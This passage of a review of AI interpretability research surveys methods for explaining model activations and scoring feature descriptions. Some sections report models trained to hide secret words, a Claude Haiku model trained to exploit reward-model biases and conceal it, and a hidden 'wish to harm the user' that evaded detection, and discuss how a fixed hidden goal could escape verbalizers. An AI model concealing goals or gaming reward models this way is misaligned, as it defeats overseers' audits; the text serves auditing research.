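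Λ(*x*) = log *P*(*x* | owl introduction) − log *P*(*x* | train introduction),

and the scores of several lists add up. Amram also gave the assistant model and GPT-4.1 the two instructions and asked them which had produced each list. The results below are AUCs, the probability that a set of samples written under the first instruction scores higher than one written under the second. A value of 0.5 is chance, and each set has 30 samples.

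| Comparison | Base model's probabilities | Olmo assistant, asked | GPT-4.1, asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls or trains, number lists | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Owls or eagles, number lists | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Owls or no instruction, number lists | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Secret wish to harm the user or no instruction, ordinary advice | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

In the last row, the instruction also told the assistant to act helpful and harmless, and Amram removed any answer that looked suspicious. The base model's probabilities still separated the two sets, but the assistant and GPT-4.1 failed to tell them apart when asked directly. So a model closely related to the assistant computed much of the information that was missing from the assistant's answers.

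The 0.02 in the third row is further from chance than the 0.70. The Olmo assistant told the two kinds of list apart almost perfectly but attached the wrong label nearly every time. It had found a real distinction but could not identify which kind of list was the owls. Amram did not reverse the scores, because knowing to do so would have required labelled examples.

The method needs both introductions in advance, so it can choose between two descriptions but can't write one. Amram's results come from one researcher working with small models, though a second model family, Qwen2.5, gave similar results for the base model.

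They may seem to conflict with *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), where a simple classifier trained to tell a teacher's number lists from ordinary ones had an AUC of 0.53. But that figure is for single lists, and Amram's method reaches only 0.62 on a single list. If the lists are independent and their scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, the AUC for *k* lists is

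AUCₖ = Φ(√*k* · Φ⁻¹(AUC₁)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Starting from 0.62, 30 lists give 0.95, close to the 0.96 that Amram measured. Starting from 0.53, they give 0.66. A trace too weak to find in any single example can thus be clear in a large set, and an explainer that reads ten or twenty passages may never have enough evidence to notice it.

A trait is sometimes easier to find in the trained student than in the data. According to *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), a trait tied to a single word raises the student's score for that word, so an auditor can find the trait without knowing it in advance. If a broader behaviour has no such word, the auditor can observe only its symptoms.

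### What a model can report about its own activations

The last cause is that the explainer may hold the relevant information in a form that doesn't affect its words. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Anthropic's Claude models can put into words only a small part of what they represent.

They found this part by measuring how a small change to an activation would affect the model's later words. For each layer ℓ, they computed

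*J*_ℓ = E[∂**h**_final / ∂**h**_ℓ],

which is how much the final layer moves, at the same position and later ones, when the activation at layer ℓ moves slightly. The average E runs over 1,000 ordinary prompts. Multiplying by the matrix that turns final activations into word scores then gives one direction for each word, which raises the model's tendency to use that word at some point. The researchers call the method the J-lens. They found that about 25 of these directions are active at once in the middle layers, and they call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

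To test how much the J-space part of an activation matters, the researchers split the model's activation for a concept into that part and the remainder. The J-space part carried only 6–7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and swapped its choice for another inside the activations. Swapping along the J-space part put the replacement among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for a change of the same size along the remainder.

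This comparison is partly circular because the researchers defined the J-space by its effect on words. A second experiment is more informative because the model uses the same information in two ways. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue text with lines of a fixed width. It broke its lines at about the right column, although no number appeared in the J-space, and changing any count there from the forties to the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the J-space and the model answered "46". The same change then moved its answer to "65". The results were similar on eleven passages.

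A model can therefore use different representations to compute a distinction and to state it. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position, the model still sorted sentences by sentiment about as well as before, but did far worse at summarising and multi-step reasoning. A network could likewise separate late refunds from prompt ones without representing "late" in a form it could report.

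The line length appeared in the J-space when the model was asked the right question. Similarly, an explainer asked only "What does this activation represent?" may leave out something it would mention if asked about delays. These experiments studied models reporting on their own activations. If larger explainers work the same way, a map could carry the small network's distinction into a part of the explainer's space that has little effect on its words, so the description would omit the distinction even though the map preserved it.

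The J-lens can also miss information that the model could report, because it covers only single tokens. It may show "black" where the model represents "black hole". In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) have the model generate longer phrases that begin with the tokens the lens lists, then score each phrase by how closely its own activation matches the one under study. They tested five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on prompts that require an unstated intermediate concept. The method ranked the right phrase in its top ten for 36.6% of prompts when it used tokens from the J-lens, and for 54.5% when it used tokens from a related lens.

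When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the list of candidates, it ranked in the top ten in 80–99% of cases. Most failures therefore occurred because the phrase was missing from the list, rather than because it was ranked too low. A larger explainer might help by proposing better candidates, even if the subject model is better at selecting the one that fits.

### Oracles that learn to ignore a concept

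Training can make a reader worse at reporting the information it receives most often. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to give hints about a secret word ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book") without using it. They then trained activation oracles, which answer questions about inserted activations, on each copy. The oracles' training used the same questions and answers, and only the source of the activations differed.

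One might expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be the best at finding "leaf". It was the worst. For the copies that gave hints freely and had trained only on the word game, these are the shares of cases in which each kind of oracle named the secret word or something close to it:

| Oracle trained on | Exact word | Word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
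| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The "leaf" oracle could still find most other words, so it had not simply become bad at reading. When one model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the "leaf" oracle gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. All the oracles did worse on copies trained to refuse questions about the secret, and the differences between them were smaller.

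The information also reached the oracle, since a linear probe on its activations near the last layers could still identify the secret word far more often than chance. The word's probability fell in the later layers, where the oracle's answer forms. Undoing the effects of training in layers 18 to 23 restored more of that probability than undoing them anywhere else.

A likely explanation is that the secret word left a trace in nearly every activation the oracle trained on, whatever the question was. The trace never helped the oracle choose between answers, and relying on it would have led the oracle to mention leaves in unrelated answers. Training therefore rewarded the oracle for ignoring it. Bersia and Gaintseva did not identify the exact computation responsible, and their results cover one model, five words and one training method.

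Natural language autoencoders could develop a similar blind spot. Their reconstructor includes a learned constant, which can supply whatever is the same in every activation, so the verbalizer would earn no reward for describing it. If a fixed hidden goal shifted all of a model's activations by the same amount, a verbalizer trained only on that model might never mention the goal.

Copies of the subject have so far been among its most accurate explainers, but the blind spot is a reason to train an explainer on more than the subject's own activations. The oracle trained on the original model did best here because the secret word was not a constant in its training. All the oracles were the same size, so the improvement came from the choice of training data. Bersia and Gaintseva could measure the blind spot only because they had chosen the secret words themselves.

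## Testing a description on the cases it should separate

Bersia and Gaintseva could measure their oracles' blind spot because they had chosen the secret words. For most features, nobody knows the correct description, so researchers judge a description by how well it predicts where the feature fires. The score depends on which inputs they test and how they count mistakes. The same description of the late-refund feature can score 96% on one measure and 30% on another.

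### One description, five scores

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 messages, 100 of which ask for a refund, and 30 of those 100 arrive more than 30 days after purchase. The feature fires only on those 30. A reader who has only the description "refund requests" would expect it to fire on all 100.

| | Feature fires | Feature stays off |
|---|---|---|
| Refund requests | 30 | 70 |
| Other messages | 0 | 900 |

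The 70 prompt requests are false positives, meaning inputs that fit the description but don't activate the feature. There are no false negatives, which would be inputs that activate the feature without fitting the description.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all messages | (30 + 900) / 1,000 | 93% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the accuracy where the feature fires and where it stays off) | (30/30 + 900/970) / 2 | 96.4% |
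| Correlation between predicted and real firing | (30 × 900 − 70 × 0) / √(100 × 900 × 30 × 970) | 0.53 |
| Accuracy among refund requests | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Near-miss pairs (one late request, one prompt request) | a guess between two | 50% |

Accuracy mostly reflects the 900 easy messages. The feature stays off for 970 of the 1,000 messages, so a description that fitted none of them would score 97%, which is higher than the score for "refund requests".

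Balanced accuracy corrects for that, giving the empty description only 50%. But the 70 false positives are a small share of the 970 messages where the feature is off, so they lower the score only slightly. Adding 99,000 web pages unrelated to the shop raises balanced accuracy to 99.96%, although the description is still wrong about every prompt request.

The extra pages raise the correlation only from 0.53 to 0.55. A correlation of 0.53 shows that something is wrong with the description, but not whether it is too broad or too narrow. If nine of the 30 late requests mention headphones, "late refund requests about headphones" scores almost the same, 0.54, even though it is too narrow rather than too broad.

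Measuring accuracy only on refund requests exposes the mistake, but the score depends on how many of the requests are late. If 70 of the 100 requests were late, the same description would score 70%.

Near-miss pairs remove that dependence. Each pair matches a late refund request with a similarly worded prompt, such as "I bought this kettle ten weeks ago, please refund it" and "I bought this kettle two days ago, please refund it". The reader must say which one activates the feature. "Refund requests" fits both, so the reader can only guess. With the correct description, the reader gets every pair right. With the description about headphones, the reader can identify the right prompt in 30% of the pairs and has to guess on the rest, which gives an expected score of 65%.

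These pairs test only the difference between late and prompt requests. The description "Messages about something bought more than 30 days ago" would also classify all of them correctly, even though it wrongly covers the happy customer who has had a kettle for six weeks. To catch that error, a researcher needs other pairs in which both customers bought long ago and only one wants a refund. Writing pairs by hand therefore requires some idea of which differences might matter.

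### Whole passages and marked words

The two most common tests use text from a corpus instead of handwritten pairs. In both, a language model called the scorer receives a description and a few passages. In detection, it decides whether the feature fires anywhere in each passage. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether those words are the ones that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues, who introduced both tests, estimate that with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, scoring 100,000 features costs about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

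Each description was tested on 100 passages that activate its feature, spread evenly over the range of activation strengths, and 100 that don't. For a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer, the median description scored 0.76 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection. Descriptions assigned to features at random scored 0.51.

The two scores can differ widely for a single feature. The explainer described one feature as "verbs that link a subject to additional information", which scored 0.90 in fuzzing but only 0.43 in detection. The scorer correctly accepted "is needed" when it was between markers. Without the markers, the scorer couldn't identify which passages would activate the feature, because the description is too vague about context.

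With equal numbers of activating and other passages, detection accuracy equals balanced accuracy. "Refund requests" would therefore score about 96% on the shop's messages, and higher on general web text. Fuzzing is unlikely to be stricter, because the description is enough to tell the passages apart if "refund" is marked in the activating ones and an unrelated word is marked in the others. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random passages can't show whether a feature fires on a word everywhere or only in certain contexts.

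A good score may not show that the SAE has learned anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random baselines were competitive with a fully trained SAE on four common measures. Paulo and colleagues, however, found a clear difference between trained and randomly initialised SAEs, with a median fuzzing score of 0.55 for the random one. The result probably depends on how researchers build the baseline.

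### Checking GPT-4's descriptions in both directions

Huang and colleagues were early to search deliberately for both kinds of error. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted a neuron's description and write a sentence around each, then checked whether the neuron fired. To find false negatives, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fitted the description. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid.

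Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the description. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. For "refund requests", precision is 0.30 and recall is 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.30 × 1 / (0.30 + 1), or 0.46. GPT-4's descriptions averaged an F1 of only 0.56, although all of them had scored well in simulation. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0, so GPT-4's descriptions did carry information.

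The researchers also tested whether the neurons affected the network's answers. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If a set of neurons carries the year, then copying their values from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They built such tasks for numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time, and chose neurons whose descriptions mentioned the relevant concept. On most tasks, swapping these neurons had about as much effect as swapping random ones, but for numbers, GPT-4's descriptions did better than chance.

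The descriptions may still be right about what activates the neurons, because a neuron can respond to years and have little effect on the answer. But the network did contain neurons with larger effects. The swaps worked far more often when the researchers chose neurons by measuring which ones fired on the relevant words. In the first layer, the best fifth of the neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. That is still hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

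Vague wording makes such tests harder to run. Over 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". With a similarly vague description, such as "mentions of pizza and related food items", whether a sentence about mozzarella counts as a false negative depends on how the person or model running the test interprets "related".

### Scores that don't fall when a description gets worse

Oikarinen and colleagues offer an explanation for the gap between high simulation scores and low F1 scores. They tested 18 ways of scoring a description by checking whether each score fell when they damaged a correct description. In the missing labels test, they removed a random half of the inputs that the description covered. In the extra labels test, they added random inputs until it covered twice as many. The table gives the percentage of real neurons for which each score fell by more than 0.001,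 averaged over several vision and language models.

| Score | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24 | 70 |
| Recall | 99 | 0 |
| Precision | 46 | 100 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99 | 54 |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 88 | 60 |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99 | 100 |
| F1 | 94 | 100 |

Most of the failures occur for neurons that rarely fire. If a feature fires on one input in a thousand, broadening a correct description to cover twice as many inputs adds one false positive for every 999 inputs on which the feature is off. Balanced accuracy then falls only from 1 to 0.9995, while correlation falls to about 0.71. The drop in correlation is about the same however rare the feature is.

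But correlation loses this advantage when researchers compute it on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs, as OpenAI did in 2023. In the shop example, a sample of 25 late requests and 25 random messages would include fewer than two prompt refund requests on average, so the correlation for "refund requests" would rise from 0.53 to about 0.93. Oikarinen and colleagues say this sampling is why descriptions with high scores had done so poorly on F1.

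Testing a description on all inputs takes a lot of computation when the feature is rare. If a feature fires on one passage in 10,000, a scorer would have to read about 300,000 randomly sampled passages to cover 30 activations. Some tests avoid this by having a model write new inputs from the description, but Oikarinen and colleagues warn that these tests favour descriptions that are too narrow.

Five of the 18 scores, including correlation on all inputs, F1 and cosine similarity, passed both tests. Passing is only a minimum requirement. The extra inputs were random, unlike near misses, although the researchers got almost identical results when they replaced the random inputs with real broader categories. A sound score also can't make up for a sample without near misses.

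### Using similar features as near misses

An SAE can supply near misses without anyone having to guess the relevant difference. Suppose it also has a feature for refund requests made promptly. The passages that activate that feature are near misses for the late-refund feature, and the description "refund requests" fits both sets. EleutherAI proposed finding such neighbouring features by looking for ones with similar directions. According to Paulo and colleagues, earlier work found that many current descriptions can't distinguish very similar features.

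In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) measured how often different features share a description, using 722 SAE features from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Researchers had labelled these features by hand for another project. They used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits, and a label provides 6.65 of them on average. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to a choice between about seven equally likely features.

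Two features can correctly share a label. The 722 features come from different models and layers, and two of them may divide inputs in exactly the same way. McCann allows for this but doesn't measure how common it is. The annotators' notes show that at least some of the 101 features differ. One fires on plural nouns in algebra, and another fires mainly on plural nouns that are objects of prepositions. The count may also understate how much the labels overlap, because McCann compared exact wording and so treated "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different.

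He argues that detection can't reveal when features share a label, because it tests each feature separately. This is more true for rare concepts than for common ones. Most random passages contain a plural noun, so labeling a feature "plural nouns" when it fires only on plurals in algebra would produce many false positives and lower its detection score. Few random passages contain a refund request, so detection wouldn't reveal that the label "refund requests" is too broad for a feature that fires only on some of them.

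As a remedy, McCann proposes a discrimination score. For a feature *f* with description *E*, it takes *k* similar features *g* and computes

*S* = (1/*k*) Σ_g P[*J*(*t*⁺, *E*) > *J*(*t*⁻, *E*)],

where *J* is the scorer's estimate that a text activates the described feature, *t*⁺ is a text that activates *f* but not *g*, and *t*⁻ is one that activates *g* but not *f*. If *E* fits both texts equally well, the score should be about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, McCann estimates that this costs about 32 times as much as a single detection score. He hasn't yet run it.

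The choice of neighbours would need some care. McCann picks the features that most often fire on the same texts as *f*. A feature for refund requests made promptly never fires on the same message as the late-refund feature, so this rule would miss it. The rule could pick a feature for all refund requests, but that feature fires on every late request, so no text could serve as *t*⁺. A partly overlapping feature, such as one for refund requests about kettles, would work. Choosing neighbours by direction, as EleutherAI does, might also find the feature for requests made promptly.

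McCann also suggests dividing each detection score by the number of features that share the description. This takes almost no compute, but an explainer could avoid the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural" instead of "plural nouns".

### Counterexamples aimed at one description

Researchers can also look for near misses by starting from the text. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) select sentences that are close to the activating ones but don't activate the feature. They report that these sentences expose biases in existing methods, whose descriptions tend to be too broad. They also have the explainer write descriptions with several components, to cover features that respond to more than one thing, and revise them over several rounds. Both changes improved the descriptions.

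A later study shows how much such tests can change the interpretation of a feature. Researchers often search for "reasoning features" by choosing the SAE features that fire more strongly on step-by-step solutions than on other text, but these solutions also contain more words like "wait" and "therefore". In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the 100 strongest candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each candidate, they inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate it into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination.

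For the remaining candidate features the researchers analysed, a language model proposed what each feature might detect, then wrote false positives and false negatives. The false positives were texts that activated the feature without containing reasoning, such as a chatty complaint about a noisy coffee machine. For the false negatives, the model reworded passages of reasoning, keeping their meaning, until the feature stopped firing. None of the features met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

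Those criteria are strict. A feature had to keep firing when the wording changed, and the researchers classified each feature by the strongest effect among several ways of inserting words, which makes a feature more likely to count as word-driven. A determined search will also find a counterexample to almost any short description. A counterexample shows that the description isn't exactly right, but not how often it fails on ordinary text. For the shop, one odd message that "late refund requests" misclassifies matters much less than the 70 ordinary ones that "refund requests" misclassifies.

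### A larger scorer changes the result

In all of these tests, the score also depends on the model that applies the description. Paulo and colleagues gave the same descriptions to three scorers and report these medians:

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

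Larger scorers generally give higher scores, though Claude's detection score is slightly below that of the 70B Llama. These differences are as large as those from improving the explainer. Replacing an 8B explainer with a 70B one also raised the median scores from 0.70 to 0.76 in fuzzing and from 0.70 to 0.74 in detection. The paper gives the same fuzzing and detection figures for the 8B model as explainer and as scorer, including the ranges around the medians. One set may be a copying error, so the size of the effect for the smallest scorer is uncertain. The rise in simulation scores from the 70B Llama to Claude doesn't depend on those figures.

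When researchers upgrade the explainer and the scorer together, they can't tell which upgrade raised the scores. Comparisons between explainers therefore need to use the same scorer, and that scorer has to be good enough to use the better descriptions.

Suppose a weak scorer can recognise refund requests but can only guess whether they are late. Given the correct description, "late refund requests", it would accept 15 of the 30 late requests and 35 of the 70 prompt ones, for a balanced accuracy of (15/30 + 935/970) / 2, or 73%. Given "refund requests", it would score 96.4%. The correct description scores 23 points lower because applying it requires a judgement that the scorer can't make.

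In this example, the scorer must judge the delay correctly in more than 93% of refund requests for the correct description to get the higher balanced accuracy. On near-miss pairs, the correct description scores higher whenever the scorer does better than guessing. If a larger explainer's descriptions capture finer distinctions than a smaller one's, ordinary detection with a modest scorer could therefore rate them no higher, or even lower. This may partly explain why Paulo and colleagues found so little improvement beyond 70-billion-parameter explainers.

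### Functions with a known answer

One way to check a scorer is to give it a description known to be correct, which requires a function that someone already understands. A programmer can write a function that returns 1 for late refund requests and 0 for everything else, then test whether an explainer outputs that rule and whether a scorer gives it a high score.

*FIND* (2023) is a benchmark of this kind, built from functions with a known structure. Explainers had access only to the functions' inputs and outputs. An explainer could try inputs such as "Japan", "Mexico" and "Peru", observe the results, and write a description. The benchmark's designers could compare that description with others or use it to predict what the function would do. They concluded that methods relying on the language models of the time were unlikely to automate even high-level interpretability tasks robustly. Those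 models are now three years old, so the conclusion is weak evidence about current explainers.

Cases with known answers can also show that a score is unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checks a standard set of SAE quality measures in three ways, one of which uses synthetic SAEs with a known ground truth, and advises against two of the measures.

The main doubt about such benchmarks is whether the functions people build resemble the ones networks learn. A designer usually writes a function from a rule, so it is sure to have a short description. A learned feature may have none, or it may follow a simple rule with odd exceptions, such as firing on any refund request that mentions a birthday. A benchmark of built functions can test whether an explainer finds a short description when one exists, but not what it does when there isn't one. In that case, a good explainer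 should report that there is none instead of inventing one.

In the weight-reading experiments by Goworek and colleagues, the explainers were much better at recovering the rules of a network written by a language model than the rules of trained networks, which gives some reason to take the doubt seriously.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared ways of scoring descriptions, using neurons that a network had learned but whose purpose people know. The last layer of an image classifier has one neuron for each category, so the category's name should describe that neuron well. They used each method to score every neuron against every candidate description, then measured how well the scores ranked the right pairs above the wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0. Correlation on all inputs did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87. F1 reached 0.81, accuracy 0.72,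 and correlation on top and random inputs only 0.66.

Most of the wrong pairs in such a test are probably easy to reject, since they match a neuron with an unrelated category. The category name also describes only what the neuron was supposed to learn, which may differ from what it did learn. A neuron trained to recognise dogs might also respond to leads and kennels. A description that mentioned them would be more accurate than the category name but would count as wrong.

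## Testing whether the words depend on the activation and whether the activation matters

The tests in the last section suit features, which fire on only some inputs. A verbalizer's description of a single activation is harder to check, because it can be true of the input without describing anything about the small network. Suppose the shop's network processes the message "Bought in January, now it's June, refund please". A large explainer could recover those words from the activation, work out the delay itself and write "late refund request". It would write the same thing even if the small network had never separated late requests from prompt ones.

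A stronger explainer makes this more likely, since it can infer more from the same words. Withholding the activation, as *Universal Activation Verbalizer* did in its controls, won't expose the problem, because the explainer does need the activation, but only to recover the text.

### Answering from the text alone

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined whether common tests of verbalizers can detect this. (Millicent Li, the first author, is not the Li of *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*.) They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal state but not by prompting the model.

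The six tasks came from earlier papers, which had offered them as evidence for verbalizers. Each task is to give a fact related to something it mentions, such as the currency of the United States. The subject and the explainer both started as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One explainer was trained on LatentQA's questions, and the other was Patchscopes, which needs no training.

For an input-only baseline, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of Llama the original text and the question, with no activation. They also trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to turn activations back into text, then gave an ordinary copy of Llama the rebuilt text and the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

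| Task | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes | Original text only | Rebuilt text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 79 | 31 | 82 | 82 |
| Food's country | 45 | 21 | 58 | 59 |
| Athlete's position | 66 | 41 | 59 | 58 |
| Athlete's sport | 84 | 73 | 76 | 76 |
| Product's company | 67 | 32 | 67 | 68 |
| Star's constellation | 41 | 28 | 43 | 42 |
| Average | 64 | 38 | 64 | 64 |

On average, the trained verbalizer did no better than a model given only the text. It did significantly better on the two tasks about athletes and significantly worse on foods. Some of its lead may come from the scoring, which accepted an answer only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens. The verbalizer had learned to answer briefly, while an ordinary model may use up the 20 tokens before it gets to the answer.

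Text rebuilt from the activations at every position scored within a point of the original text on every task, so the activations contained nearly all the words that the answers depend on. Rebuilding the text from a single activation worked less well, but the best version still beat Patchscopes on five of the six tasks when both used only one layer.

The tie doesn't prove that the verbalizer was rebuilding the text. Both models have learned that Americans pay in dollars. A verbalizer that decoded "dollar" from the subject's activations would score the same as one that decoded "United States" and supplied the currency from its own training, so a high score on these tasks is not evidence that a verbalizer decodes anything beyond the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their five tests of natural language autoencoders (NLAs). A language model given the full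 text would probably do well on all of them, so they use the tests only to compare NLAs with one another.

Text inversion is a particular concern with activation oracles because one of their three training tasks is to reproduce the words around an activation. According to *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda raised this concern in a 2026 workshop paper, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) cites the same paper for a different complaint, that the oracles' answers tend to be vague or made up.

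Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had similar trouble with oracles they trained themselves. When they asked one why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks as it did, the oracle gave a made-up reason about memorable brand names. Simple changes to a question's wording also raised or lowered scores by about 10%. Better training might help, since these oracles were trained on a single narrow dataset, but any question still gives the explainer information it can use to guess the answer. If a researcher asks whether the subject model represents the user as Russian, "yes" is weaker evidence than an unprompted mention of Russian.

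NLA descriptions also copy text, sometimes whole sentences from the input. They can't copy the entire input, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer.

### Facts that only one of the models knows

To test whether a verbalizer reports the subject model's knowledge or its own, Li and colleagues trained the subject on facts that the explainer had not been trained on. They invented people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on biographies of them and interviews with them. In the first version of the data, the details fitted the names, so a reader could often guess the country. In the second, the researchers shuffled the details between people. In the third, they made up both the names and the details.

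The trained verbalizer gave the right country 72% of the time when the details fitted the names, but only 3% after shuffling. On the made-up version, every method scored zero on all six kinds of detail, although the subject had learned the facts. When the verbalizer read the subject trained on shuffled details, its answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones the subject had learned, apparently because it inferred the name and guessed the details from that.

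Patchscopes still scored 24% on sports and 27% on board games after shuffling. It produces one answer per layer of the explainer and gets credit if any is right, so it will often name the right sport by luck because there are few popular sports.

The zeros might also occur because the network looks up a person's favourite food only when the fact is needed, so it was never in the activations. Li and colleagues later trained a simple probe to predict such details from the subject's activations, using made-up people with at most ten possible answers for each kind of detail. The probe was right 18–38% of the time, when guessing would give at least 10%, so there may not have been much for a verbalizer to read.

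That explanation doesn't work for the reverse experiment, in which the explainer had learned about the made-up people and the subject had not. A verbalizer that reported only information from the subject would have failed. The trained verbalizer got 12–45% right, depending on the kind of detail, and Patchscopes got 24–50%. Averaged over the six kinds, the trained verbalizer scored 27% here, compared with 24% when both models had learned the facts. Some of these answers will have been lucky guesses, but the subject can't have supplied any knowledge of these people.

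A capacity gap also tends to produce this arrangement, since a larger explainer usually has knowledge that the subject lacks. Li and colleagues tested only 8-billion-parameter models and left the effect of size to future work. They conclude that the tests need better controls, not that verbalizers are useless. One control they propose is to collect inputs to which the two models respond differently and check whether the explainer's answer changes when it receives the subject's activations.

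The same uncertainty affects another NLA result. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of biases in the models that score answers during training. They then taught it to exploit those biases and hide this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA on ordinary text and applied it to this model. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, even when the prompt was general. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of this model, so it had learned about the study too. This makes the result weaker evidence that the mentions of the study came from the activation. An auditor may not mind, because the knowledge came from the model's training either way.

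### The same text in different models

A more direct control is to keep the text fixed and change the subject. Let *T* be the text, θ₁ and θ₂ the parameters of two subjects, and *D* the description. If the explainer uses the activation only to recover the text, then

P(*D* | *T*, θ₁) = P(*D* | *T*, θ₂),

and any consistent difference between the descriptions has to come from the subjects.

Torrielli and colleagues ran this test with fine-tuned copies of four models. Each copy hid a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"), as did the models that Bersia and Gaintseva used. The verbalizers came from NLAs trained on the original models and had never received an activation from the copies. All three copies of a model processed the same prompts, which asked for the secret but contained none of the three words. The researchers had the verbalizer describe the activation at every position and counted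 how often the secret word appeared in the descriptions.

| Model | Descriptions with the copy's own word | Descriptions with another copy's word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.5% | 0.3% |

At one position in the question "What is the secret word in this text?", the verbalizer's description for the "moon" copy of Gemma 3 12B mentioned a celestial body, the one for the "ship" copy mentioned ships, and the one for the "snow" copy mentioned snow, ice and weather. Text inversion can't explain these differences, because the text was the same each time. The verbalizer's own knowledge can't either, because it had no way other than the activation to tell which copy it was reading. The words specific to each copy were right, but much of the surrounding description was invented, and all three descriptions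 mentioned trivia or word puzzles that were not in the prompt.

Even for Gemma 3 27B, which had the highest rate, the word was missing from about 75% of the descriptions. However, it often appeared in descriptions of positions before the subject's reply. For the Llama copies, it appeared in the descriptions of 21% of positions in the user's message and 15% of those in the reply. The largest model did not give the best results, but each verbalizer was the same size as its subject, so this does not show how a difference in size between the two would affect the results.

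### Describing the difference between two models

Another way to remove the text is to subtract it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, ran one text through a fine-tuned model and its original, and gave the verbalizer the difference

Δ = **h**_tuned − **h**_original

at one position. Whatever the two models represent in the same way cancels out, including most of the information about the text.

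An NLA trains only on whole activations, so it might not work on differences between them. To check, the researchers used analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to Iraq". They took the activation for "Greece", subtracted the one for "Athens", added the one for "Baghdad", and had the verbalizer describe the result. At the best position, 80–87% of descriptions included the target word (here, "Iraq"), depending on the model, and almost none included the subtracted word. "Baghdad" might suggest Iraq without any arithmetic, so they also looked only at analogies where descriptions of the third word's activation never included the target. The target still appeared in 77–82% of descriptions of the arithmetic result.

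They then tested differences on 20 secret words for each of the same four models, using ordinary prompts such as a request for a poem about rain in a desert town. The descriptions included the secret word for most of the fine-tuned copies. They did so most reliably at positions before the user's message. Activations there are the same whatever the user asks, so an auditor wouldn't need to think of a revealing prompt. At positions inside the message, the descriptions included the word at rates mostly below 30%. Gemma 3 12B gave the weakest results overall.

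The verbalizers often produced "book", and less often "song", whichever copy they were describing, so the appearance of either word was not good evidence that it was the secret. For Qwen, "book" appeared in 40% of cases where the secret was something else. Without the other copies for comparison, "book" would have looked like one of the method's best results.

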